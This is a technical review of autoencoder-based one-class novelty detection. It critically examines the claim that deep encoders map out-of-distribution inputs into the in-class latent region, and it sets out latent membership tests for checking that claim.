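# Why deep encoders map out-of-distribution inputs into the in-distribution region: open-set risk in reconstruction-based novelty detection

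## How an autoencoder is used to detect novelty

One-class novelty detection decides whether a new input belongs to a known class, using only examples of that class for training. A factory may have thousands of pictures of sound parts and hardly any of broken ones. A bank records far more ordinary payments than frauds, and next year's frauds may not resemble last year's. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain that an ordinary classifier rarely works in such cases because labelled anomalies are scarce and the few that exist do not represent the rest. The usual solution is to model the known class alone and treat departures from it as novel.

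In-class data are samples of the known class. All other inputs are out-of-class, though researchers also call them novelties, anomalies or out-of-distribution inputs. The task has several names too. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, call the setting semi-supervised and give "one-class classification" as its older name. Ruff and colleagues find this use of "semi-supervised" confusing and keep the term for training sets that include some labelled anomalies. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, place the task within open-set recognition, where a classifier must label the classes it knows and reject all others. Novelty detection is then the extreme case with a single known class.

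### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers E(x), the latent code. The decoder G turns the code back into something of the input's original size, the reconstruction G(E(x)). Training adjusts the weights of both halves so as to minimise the average squared distance between the N training samples and their reconstructions:

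(1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − G(E(xᵢ))‖²

If the code could hold as many numbers as the input, the network would reconstruct it perfectly by copying and learn nothing about the data. Designers therefore usually make the code much shorter than the input, and the middle layer that holds it is called the bottleneck. The autoencoder in *Unsupervised Consensus-Based Anomaly Detection for Spatiotemporal Malaria Incidence in Ghana* (2026) compresses nine numbers into four and expands them to nine again. In *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2020) compress a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers, into a code of 100.

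Compression on this scale works only if the data are fairly regular. Ruff and colleagues call this the manifold assumption, meaning that the data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. Handwritten eights differ in slant and stroke thickness, but their pixels do not vary independently, so a code can record the slant and thickness, and the decoder can reconstruct the rest. When both halves of the network are linear, the surface is flat and is the same one that principal component analysis finds, but deep networks can fit curved surfaces.

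In the one-class setting, the training set contains only in-class data, so the objective determines how the network treats in-class data and does not constrain how it treats any other input.

### Score and threshold

A detector reduces each input to one number, the novelty score s(x), where higher means more novel. It flags the input if s(x) reaches a threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. For an autoencoder the standard score is the reconstruction error:

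s(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖²

If an in-class image has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the network returns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is the sum of squared differences, 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. If an out-of-class input of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 comes back as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.21. Any threshold between 0.02 and 1.21 separates the two.

In practice, the scores of in-class and out-of-class inputs overlap, so raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms but increases missed novelties, which are out-of-class inputs that score below τ. The malaria study flags every observation whose error exceeds the 90th percentile. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) flags the top 5% of errors. Such rules fix the number of alarms in advance, so they flag inputs even in a batch that contains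 no novelties. A designer who has clean in-class data can instead hold some of it back and set τ at, say, the 95th percentile of its scores, which should produce false alarms on about 5% of future in-class inputs. The rate of missed novelties remains unknown, because in-class data can't be used to estimate it. How much that matters depends on the use. Ruff and colleagues contrast a fraud office whose analysts can examine only a fixed number of alarms a day with a card company that blocks the card at every alarm and angers a customer each time it is wrong.

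### Reconstruction error and latent distance

Reconstruction error compares the input with the decoder's output. A second family of scores rests on different assumptions and uses only the encoder, scoring an input by where its code lies in the latent space.

Salehi and colleagues identify two assumptions behind using reconstruction error to detect novelty. An autoencoder trained on in-class data should reconstruct unseen in-class inputs about as well as its training samples, and it should reconstruct out-of-class inputs less well. Either assumption can fail, since a one-pixel shift can produce a large error even when the reconstruction is otherwise perfect, as Salehi and colleagues point out, and Bouman and Heskes show that some autoencoders reconstruct inputs far from all training data without any error. The default error metric is squared pixel difference, but a designer can also compare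 the input and its reconstruction through the internal features of another network, as Park and colleagues do to detect a change of object rather than of pixels.

The simplest score of the second family is the latent distance l(x) = d(E(x), M), where M is the in-class region, the part of latent space where training places the codes of in-class data. Deep SVDD, described by Ruff and colleagues, trains an encoder to pull all in-class codes towards one centre c and scores a new input by its distance from c. Other detectors fit a probability distribution to the in-class codes and treat a code in a low-density region as novel. All of these methods assume that the encoder places out-of-class inputs where in-class codes are rare or absent. Deep SVDD's training objective does not by itself ensure this, because an encoder that sent every input to c would minimise the distance perfectly and detect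 nothing. Designers therefore add constraints to prevent this solution. An autoencoder is less exposed to this failure, since a decoder that always received the same code could only return the same average image, at a high reconstruction error.

The two scores can give conflicting results for the same input. If the encoder maps an out-of-class input into M, the input's latent distance is zero, and no threshold on that distance will separate it from in-class data. Its reconstruction error may still be large if the decoder produces an output that resembles the known class rather than the input.

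### Why designers want a compact in-class region

A one-class model can easily avoid false alarms by enclosing the training data in a ball large enough to accept every in-class sample, but such a ball also accepts most novelties. Ruff and colleagues derive the principle of minimum volume from this tradeoff, under which the model should enclose the known data as tightly as it can.

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained an autoencoder only on handwritten 8s and found that it also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. When they decoded points along a path in latent space between the codes of two 8s, some of the outputs looked like 1s. Training had constrained the decoder's output at the codes of the 8s but not between them, so an actual 1 could be encoded to a point on that path and reconstructed with little error. OCGAN addresses this by training the decoder to produce an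 8 from every point in a bounded region of latent space. A 1 whose code falls in that region is then reconstructed as an 8, which gives a large error.

Their design bounds the codes first. The last layer of the encoder applies tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, so that a code of d numbers always lies inside a d-dimensional cube. A second network, the latent discriminator D, then receives either the code of an in-class sample or a point z drawn uniformly from the cube, and outputs a probability D(z) that it has received a uniform point. Its loss is

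L = −( mean of log D(z) + mean of log(1 − D(E(x))) )

Training changes the weights of D to lower L and the weights of the encoder to raise it. If training reaches equilibrium, in-class codes are indistinguishable from points drawn uniformly from the cube, so they fill it evenly. Filling the cube matters as much as staying within it, because the decoder would be untrained in any unused part and might produce anything there. Another discriminator compares real in-class images with images decoded from random points in the cube, which pushes the decoder to produce in-class images from every point in it.

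Park and colleagues kept the cube, M = [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰, and the latent discriminator but removed the tanh, which they think can crowd in-class codes together and so harm reconstruction of the known class. With tanh, every input has a code inside the cube, so its latent distance, measured from the code to the cube, is always zero. Without it, the encoder can output any 100 numbers, and training draws only in-class codes into M, so where out-of-class codes land has to be measured. Park and colleagues claim that these codes also land inside M because of a weakness of deep encoders.

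### The one-class test and AUROC

Researchers mostly compare such detectors on image collections made for ordinary classification: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of vehicle and animal). They treat one class as known, train on that class alone and test on unseen images of all ten. They repeat this for each class and average the ten results. There are two versions of the test. In one, researchers train on 80% of the known class and test on the remaining 20% and an equal number of out-of-class images. In the other, they keep the official division into training and test images, so out-of-class test images outnumber in-class ones by about nine to one.

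The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novelties caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves through all its possible values. The area beneath it equals the probability that a random out-of-class input scores as more novel than a random in-class one, which makes it possible to work out small cases by hand. Let three in-class inputs score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three out-of-class inputs 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. There are nine pairs to compare:

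| Out-of-class score | Against 0.10 | Against 0.20 | Against 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | higher | higher | lower |
| 0.50 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.60 | higher | higher | higher |

The out-of-class input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89 (a tie would count as half a pair). The threshold τ has to be chosen separately. At τ = 0.25, the detector catches all three out-of-class inputs but raises one false alarm. Raising τ to 0.45 removes the false alarm but causes the detector to miss one out-of-class input.

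If the three out-of-class inputs instead score 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, they score higher than zero, one and two of the in-class inputs respectively, which gives 3/9, or 0.33. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A lower value means the detector ranks out-of-class inputs as more familiar than the class it was trained on. Reversing the score would raise the figure to 0.67, but a designer without out-of-class data cannot know that the score needs reversing, and the original order may be correct for the next kind of novelty.

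Perera and colleagues (2019) reported such values for a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.386 when cars were the known class, and the same when trucks were. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) show one way this can happen in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* They trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error was roughly nine times smaller on the most strongly blurred images than on the sharp ones (37.01 against 27.59 decibels, where higher means less error), because it rebuilt fine detail badly and blurred images have little of it. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur settings.

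The three collections differ greatly in difficulty. On MNIST in 2019, the full system of Perera and colleagues averaged 0.975, but the plain autoencoder in their ablation already reached 0.957. The latent discriminator alone raised this to 0.959, too small a gain to draw conclusions from, and the image discriminator raised it to 0.971, so most of the improvement came from controlling what the decoder produces. On CIFAR-10 the same system averaged 0.657, and Park and colleagues reached 0.741 in 2020. They acknowledged that detectors with some outside help, such as knowledge of how images behave under rotation, generally did better. Yamaç and colleagues still use the test in 2026 and report 0.717 on CIFAR-10, but they selected their trained networks on a validation set that contained anomalies, which a strict one-class setting would not allow.

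The test is also limited because its novelties are all whole objects of another kind. Ruff and colleagues warn that a detector may do well on them and still be untested on simpler faults such as added noise.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen to move a network's output as far as possible. Usually, no pixel may change by more than a limit ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find such a change. It computes how the novelty score responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, sets any pixel that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit, and repeats. Steps in the opposite direction raise the score and turn an in-class input into a false alarm. The same procedure can target the latent code instead of the score. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty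 Detection* (2021) reports that the novelty detectors of its time were vulnerable to such perturbations. By contrast, an ordinary photograph of a horse shown to a detector trained only on trucks is far from every training image and has not been optimized to fool the detector.

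## Open-set risk and the argument from adversarial vulnerability

Park and colleagues expect out-of-class codes to land inside M because of adversarial vulnerability and open-set risk, which is the danger that a system treats inputs of unknown classes as known. Both ideas come from earlier research on classifiers, where they had narrower meanings. The argument depends on whether they also apply to an autoencoder that receives ordinary out-of-class images, such as the horse shown to a truck detector.

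### Open space risk

A classifier normally learns by minimising its empirical risk R_E, the errors it makes on the training data. Empirical risk gives no reason to accept or reject a point in a region without training data. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, added a penalty for accepting such regions. Let f(x) = 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of the known class, and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball that contains all the training examples of that class, and let O be the accepted part of the ball that lies far from those examples. The open space risk is

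R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The denominator is the volume the classifier accepts within the ball, and the numerator is the part of that volume far from the known data. The risk is 0 if the classifier accepts nothing far from the data and approaches 1 if nearly everything it accepts is far away.

The formula depends only on volume, so a region where no real input falls counts as much as an equally large region where many do. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one of several possible definitions. They justify the equal weighting by the principle of indifference, arguing that there is no basis for preferring one label to another far from the known data.

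A classifier that accepted only tiny neighbourhoods of its training points would have almost no open space risk, but it would also reject most new members of the class. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as the search for the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where the constant λ sets the weight of training errors. "Open set risk" is their name for this sum. Park and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for the danger itself.

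### Why a half-space accepts distant points

A linear classifier in two dimensions shows the problem. Suppose the training points of the known class cluster around (2, 1) and those of another class around (−2, 1). The line that separates them with the widest margin is the vertical axis, so the classifier accepts every point with x₁ > 0. This includes (1000, −400), which is about a thousand units from all the training data. The classifier's score is proportional to distance from the line, so this point scores 500 times as high as a typical training point of the known class.

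We can compute the risk using two discs centred on the origin, one of radius 3, which is large enough to hold the training data, and one of radius 30. The ring between them is treated as open space. The classifier accepts half of each disc, an area of 450π in the large one and 4.5π in the small one, so R_O = 1 − 4.5π/450π = 0.99. With an outer radius of 300, the risk is 0.9999. In d dimensions, with inner radius r and outer radius R, the risk is 1 − (r/R)^d, which tends to 1 as the outer ball grows. In 100 dimensions, an outer ball only twice as wide as the inner one brings the risk within 10⁻³⁰ of 1.

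Scheirer and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only the slab between them. In the example, it might accept only points with x₁ between 1 and 3. They argue that the risk then falls to zero as the ball grows, because the share of the ball inside a slab of fixed thickness shrinks to zero. That strip covers about 4% of the disc of radius 30 and 0.4% of the disc of radius 300, while the half-plane covers about half of both.

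However, these percentages are relative to the whole ball, whereas R_O is relative to the accepted region alone. Measured by R_O, the strip's risk is about 0.93 at radius 30 and 0.99 at radius 300, because the strip still extends without limit in one direction. An accepted region has a low risk by both calculations only if it is bounded on all sides, like a disc around the training points.

In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues tested linear support vector machines, which are half-space classifiers, on hand-designed image features such as histograms of edge directions. They did not test deep networks. In one experiment, they trained on 70 images of the known class and 14 from each of five other classes, then tested on 30 images of the known class and 435 images from 87 other classes. Across their tests, the slab version had a significantly higher F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall)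 than ordinary linear machines in all but one comparison.

### From pixels to features

Scheirer and colleagues did not specify how to measure "far" or in which space. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed measuring open space risk in a network's feature space rather than pixel space. They looked for a layer in which images of unknown classes would be outliers even if they were not outliers in pixel space. Researchers now usually define the risk in feature space. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, describe it as the risk of assigning a known class to distant regions of the representation space. They try to make known classes compact to leave the rest of the space for unknown ones. Park and colleagues also want a compact region, but they expect unknown inputs to fall inside it.

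Bendale and Boult worked with AlexNet, a network that others had trained to distinguish 1,000 classes of photograph. Its last layer, softmax, converts 1,000 class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so some known class always comes first. Their replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class in four steps:

1. For each known class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
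2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its score vector to the average of each of its ten highest-scoring classes. The more extreme the distance, the more of that class's score moves to "unknown".
4. Compute probabilities over all 1,001 classes. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

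Suppose an image scores 10, 2 and 1 on three classes. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.9995. If the image lies so far from that class's average that OpenMax moves 70% of the top score to "unknown", the scores become 3, 2 and 1, with 7 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 0.97, so OpenMax rejects the image.

Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in the space of score vectors, but their proof does not extend to the space of inputs. If a linear encoder maps 3,072 pixel values to a code of 100 numbers, the input can change along at least 2,972 independent directions without changing the code. Even a tiny region of codes therefore corresponds to a set of inputs that extends along all those directions until the pixel values reach their limits. Likewise, a compact M bounds the codes that a detector accepts but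 need not bound the inputs.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. Fooling images are synthetic pictures that look meaningless to people but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. OpenMax correctly classified 3,450 more of these 80,000 images (4.3%) than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the unmodified network. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. Its F-measure was 0.595, against 0.407 for the slab method of Scheirer and colleagues on the same features. These 2015 results come from a network that classified only about 57% of known images correctly. According to Bahavan and colleagues, work in 2022 showed that well-trained ordinary classifiers can match or exceed methods built for open-set recognition.

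In their 2015 study, Bendale and Boult also observed that an ordinary image from an unknown class often has a score vector far from the average for the class it most resembles. The exceptions were mainly images of closely related classes, such as another kind of shark, and images in which the object is small.

Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their OpenMax experiments because the result would depend on which images they made. OpenMax can reject a hammerhead shark altered to pass as a scuba diver, but they expected it to miss one altered to pass as a great white shark. They also distinguished adversarial images from standard open space risk, which concerns inputs far from the training data, because an adversarial image is near a training sample in input space.

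Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, later attacked OpenMax directly. They started with eight photographs, two patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. OpenMax labelled all four meaningless images "unknown", while softmax classified them as a coral reef, a coil, velvet and a window screen. They then altered each of the twelve images until its score vector came close to the average for a chosen class, and repeated this for every available class. Between 94.7% and 100% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the starting image, and most of the changes were very hard to see.

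So an attacker could steer these features to almost any class, but the unaltered foreign images still lay outside the known classes. Four images are a small sample, and none was a natural photograph, but they show that one network can have both properties. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that OpenMax leaves the features unchanged, so it did not achieve this separation by altering them.

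### The argument of 2020

Park and colleagues chose a deep encoder on purpose, so that it would be unable to tell in-class from out-of-class inputs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training reduces the latent distance l(x) = d(E(x), M) on in-class data.
2. The encoder is a deep network, and deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks and open-set risk.
3. Training therefore reduces l(x) on out-of-class inputs as well. The set of out-of-class inputs with l(x) < ε, for a small ε, is "significantly large" and lies near the in-class data.
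4. The codes of out-of-class inputs therefore tend to fall inside M.

The decoder then turns those codes into in-class images, which gives a large reconstruction error.

In the loss behind the first step, Park and colleagues misprint the term for in-class codes as log D(1 − E(xᵢ)), where D is the latent discriminator. As printed, the term would draw the codes into the cube [0, 2]¹⁰⁰ instead of [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰, because D receives 1 − E(x) rather than E(x). Their plotted codes lie between −1 and 1, so the experiments evidently used the standard form, log(1 − D(E(xᵢ))), as in OCGAN's loss. The printed loss also has a minus sign in front of the sum. Since the discriminator is supposed to maximise the loss, this sign would train it to be wrong. Their loss for images has the same errors.

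The first step is sound with the standard form. The loss does not contain the distance l(x), because D compares two distributions and does not measure how far each code is from the cube. But at equilibrium, in-class codes fill M evenly, as in OCGAN, so l(x) is zero for practically all in-class training data. How well this holds for new in-class images depends on how well the encoder generalises.

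### Do the cited studies support the argument?

Park and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues and a method for finding adversarial perturbations as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable. The 2013 paper cannot show that depth creates open-set risk, because its examples of high risk are linear classifiers. These accept a whole half-space, including points at any distance from the training data, so a shallow encoder might be as exposed to this risk as a deep one. Park and colleagues' ablations removed parts of the training loss, restored the tanh and changed the layers used for comparing images, but did not vary the encoder's depth.

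Open-set risk is also a weak explanation here, because it is largely another name for what needs explaining. An encoder is vulnerable to open-set risk if it treats unknown inputs as known. If treating them as known means placing their codes in M, the premise restates the conclusion. Scheirer and colleagues' formula does not help, because it measures the volume of the accepted region and ignores which inputs are likely to occur. The size of the set of inputs with small l(x) does not determine how many photographs of horses it contains.

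The other citation is *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which presents a method for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier assign a different label. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, that change is −f(x)w/‖w‖², a step straight to the boundary. For a deep network, DeepFool linearizes the network at the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average change was only 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's Euclidean norm. The experiments did not include autoencoders or images from classes the classifiers had not learned.

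Applied to novelty detection, the result would mean that a small, well-chosen change to an image of a horse can move its code into M. But if an attacker has to alter the image to do this, the original image's code was outside M. Park and colleagues' argument requires the original image's code to be inside M already, and a study of how easily images cross a boundary cannot show which side ordinary images start on.

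### From adversarial images to ordinary ones

Extending the argument from adversarial to ordinary inputs requires separate evidence, because networks respond very differently to worst-case changes than to other changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, when the decision boundary has little curvature, changing an input with d values in a random direction alters the label only if the change is roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change. Their experiments on deep classifiers agreed closely with the theory, and Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

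For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. If the smallest adversarial change is 2.3% of the size of the image, a random change would have to be about 1.3 times as large as the image. An attacker who can search a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times the smallest one, rather than 55 times.

The difference between a truck and a horse is neither random nor optimised against the encoder, so these results do not predict where the encoder maps horses. They do show that the encoder's behaviour in the worst direction is a poor guide to its behaviour in other directions.

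Park and colleagues also place the set of out-of-class inputs with small l(x) "near to the in-class data". A short calculation shows how much of this follows from the training. Suppose that the encoder never changes its code by more than K times the change in its input, and that an in-class image x₀ has l(x₀) = 0. Then, for every input x,

l(x) ≤ K‖x − x₀‖

so l(x) is below ε for every input within a distance ε/K of x₀. Any encoder with such a limit has a neighbourhood of this kind around its in-class data, whether it is deep or shallow. But an adversarially sensitive encoder has a large K, which makes the guaranteed neighbourhood smaller. With ε = 0.1, its radius is 0.1 for K = 1 and only 0.001 for K = 100. Ordinary horses lie far beyond either distance from any truck.

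Adversarial sensitivity means that nearby inputs can receive codes that are far apart. Park and colleagues' conclusion requires distant inputs, such as trucks and horses, to receive codes in the same small region. That is closer to excessive invariance, in which a large and meaningful change to the input changes the code little or not at all. A network can have both weaknesses, because it may respond strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others, but evidence of adversarial sensitivity is not evidence of excessive invariance.

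### What the loss leaves open

A weaker version of the argument drops the adversarial premise. The latent loss constrains codes only for training inputs, so nothing prevents the encoder from mapping out-of-distribution inputs into M. This is largely correct, but it does not imply that the encoder will do so.

A case in one dimension makes the difference clear. Let in-class inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let M be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the decoder be G(z) = (z + 1)/2. Compare an encoder that computes E(x) = 2x − 1 with one that computes the same number and then cuts it off at −1 and 1. They agree on all in-class data, so they have the same latent loss and the same perfect reconstruction. Given the out-of-class input 5, they differ completely:

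| Encoder | Code | Latent distance | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2x − 1, cut off at −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

With the cut-off, the foreign code lands in M and the reconstruction error shows that the input is novel, whereas without it the code lands far outside M and the decoder reproduces the input exactly. Both encoders have the same training loss, so the outcome depends on how the network extends its mapping beyond the training data, which depends on its architecture, initial weights and the course of training.

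Park and colleagues' full system does constrain the encoder on some inputs that are not real in-class images. One term of their loss, ‖z − E(G(z))‖, trains the encoder to map the image decoded from a random point z of M back to z. Early in training the decoder produces poor images, and the encoder learns to map those into M too. Park and colleagues warn that with a poor decoder this term teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct out-of-class samples, so they adjust its weight. They do not discuss the term as a reason the encoder maps out-of-class inputs into M. It could be one, at least for inputs that resemble the decoder's poor images, and it would be unrelated to adversarial vulnerability.

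### What the adversarial explanation predicts

A detector of this design works only if foreign codes land in M, whatever the cause. The cause matters when a designer changes the encoder. If adversarial vulnerability brings the codes into M, a more robust encoder could lose the behaviour the detector depends on.

The most direct test is to train two encoders on the same data with the same M, make one less sensitive to small changes in the input, and compare the share of ordinary out-of-class images whose codes fall in M. If the adversarial explanation is right, the share should be smaller for the robust encoder. An unchanged share would be evidence against the explanation, and a larger share would be stronger evidence against it. A larger share is quite possible, because an encoder with a small K cannot move its codes far from the in-class ones unless the input changes a great deal.

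The explanation also predicts that depth matters. If a linear encoder trained with the same latent loss maps as many out-of-distribution inputs into M as a deep one does, the vulnerability of deep networks is not needed to explain why those inputs land there. Removing the term that re-encodes decoded images would show how much that term contributes to the effect. Park and colleagues trained a model without it but reported only that model's detection performance.

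Stability under small changes is a less decisive test. If a foreign image lies in M only by adversarial accident, slight blurring might move it out. Bendale and Boult give one example, a hammerhead image altered to be classified as a scuba diver, which OpenMax accepted as a hammerhead again after a slight blur. However, Fawzi and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial images fill dense regions of pixel space rather than isolated points, so some would remain adversarial after small random changes. A foreign code that stays in M under noise is therefore only weak evidence against the adversarial explanation.

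The position of the codes within M is more informative. M is a cube centred on zero, so an encoder that responds only weakly to unfamiliar images could place them inside M without confusing them with any particular in-class image. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports that classifiers produce lower feature magnitudes for unknown classes than for known ones. If foreign codes cluster near the centre of M while in-class codes spread throughout it, weak activation explains the pattern better than adversarial vulnerability does.

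## How to check where out-of-class inputs land

The training loss does not constrain the codes of out-of-class inputs, so we have to measure whether they land in M. This can be done without the decoder, using only a trained encoder and a few hundred inputs each from in-class and out-of-class data.

### The procedure

1. Hold back some in-class inputs from training, and collect out-of-class inputs of several kinds.
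2. Freeze the encoder and encode both groups, with the same resizing and pixel scaling.
3. Choose a membership test, a rule that decides from the code alone whether it lies in the in-class region. If the rule needs a limit, set it on half of the held-out in-class codes, for instance so that 95% of them pass.
4. Compare the share of codes that pass in the other half with the share that pass among each kind of out-of-class input.

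The in-class inputs have to be images the encoder wasn't trained on, because it may place its training images in M more reliably than other images of the same class. Comparing out-of-class inputs with training images would then exaggerate how far away the out-of-class codes lie.

Suppose 94% of new trucks pass. If 93% of horses also pass, the test does not meaningfully separate the two groups, whereas a pass rate of 20% would mean that most horses land outside the in-distribution region. The horse pass rate is hard to interpret without the truck pass rate, because a strict test may reject most trucks too. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a pass rate near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Reporting each kind of out-of-class input separately is best, because an average over nine classes could hide that cars pass and frogs do not.

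### Five membership tests

**Bounds.** For the cube of Park and colleagues, a code passes if all 100 of its coordinates lie between −1 and 1. This is the literal content of their claim. A yes-or-no answer does not show how narrowly a code misses the cube, so it helps to report the latent distance as well:

l(x) = √( Σ max(|zₖ| − 1, 0)² )

The **norm** ‖z‖ is a code's distance from the origin. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat et al., 2026) explains why it matters in high dimensions. If a code consists of n independent standard normal numbers and n is large, its probability density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all codes lie in a thin shell about √n from it. An unusually small norm is therefore as atypical as an unusually large one, so the test needs both a lower and an upper limit.

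**Mahalanobis distance.** Let μ be the mean of the in-class codes and Σ their covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance of a code z is

D_M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance D_M measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a code two units from the mean along the first axis has D_M = 1, and a code half a unit from the mean along the second has D_M = 5.

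The covariance matrix of a 100-number code has 5,050 distinct entries, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, criticise the method for estimating such matrices from too few observations. The Mahalanobis distance also suits only codes that form a single ellipsoidal cloud. If the in-class codes form a ring, a code at the ring's empty centre has a distance of zero because the mean lies there. The test can still work in practice when the fit is poor. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a version for classifiers that performed very well, although it assumed that all classes share one covariance matrix, which they considered implausible.

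The **nearest-neighbour** score is the average distance from a code to its k nearest training codes. Ascarate and colleagues use k = 3. The test assumes no particular shape for the in-class region, but it requires storing the training codes and searching them for every new input.

**Fitted density.** A designer can fit a probability distribution to the in-class codes and reject codes improbable under it. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, adapted the Weibull fit of OpenMax to latent codes. They fitted it to the largest 5% of distances from each class mean, then set the threshold so that 95% of held-out in-class data passed. For variational autoencoders, *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) warns that fitting only the means of the encoder's output distributions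 can give a substantially different overlap than also including their variance.

### Two examples in 100 dimensions

These tests can give very different results for the same code. Suppose M = [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰ and training has succeeded, so in-class codes fill the cube evenly.

In the first example, the coordinates of an out-of-class code are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The bounds are two standard deviations from the mean, so each coordinate lies within them with probability 0.9545. The code lies in the cube only if all 100 coordinates are within bounds, which has probability 0.9545¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0095. A histogram of the coordinates would show about 95% of them within bounds, although more than 99% of the codes are outside the cube. These codes are typically close to the cube, with a latent distance of about 0.5 compared with a norm of 5.

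In the second example, every coordinate of the code is either 0.1 or −0.1, so the code lies well inside the cube. Its norm is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. A coordinate drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] has a mean square of 1/3, so an in-class code has a norm of about √(100/3) = 5.77, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The small code's norm is therefore about 18 standard deviations below the in-class average. The chance that a uniform code has a norm of 1 or less is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

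| Kind of code | Coordinates in bounds | Whole codes in the cube | Typical norm | Typical D_M | Typical distance to an in-class code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-class, uniform in the cube | 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 95% | under 1% | 5.0 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Every coordinate 0.1 or −0.1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.9 |

The last two columns show how some of these tests can fail. The small code is closer to the mean than any likely in-class code, and closer to in-class codes than they are to one another. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour test that rejects only large distances will therefore rate it as more typical of the known class than a real member. A fitted normal density has the same fault, since it is about 10²¹ times higher at the small code than at a typical in-class one. Of the five tests, only the norm with a lower limit detects the code,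 though a lower limit on D_M would also do so. This matters in practice because an encoder that responds weakly to unfamiliar images would produce such codes.

### The histograms of 2020

Park and colleagues' direct evidence for their claim is a four-panel figure, which also appears in an earlier version of their paper, *Compact Surjective Encoding Autoencoder for Unsupervised Novelty Detection* (2020). They encoded in-class and out-of-class test images into codes of 100 numbers, then drew a heat map and a histogram of the coordinate values for each group. In both groups, most values lie between −1 and 1. Park and colleagues concluded that the encoder constrains out-of-class codes "into (or near to)" the cube.

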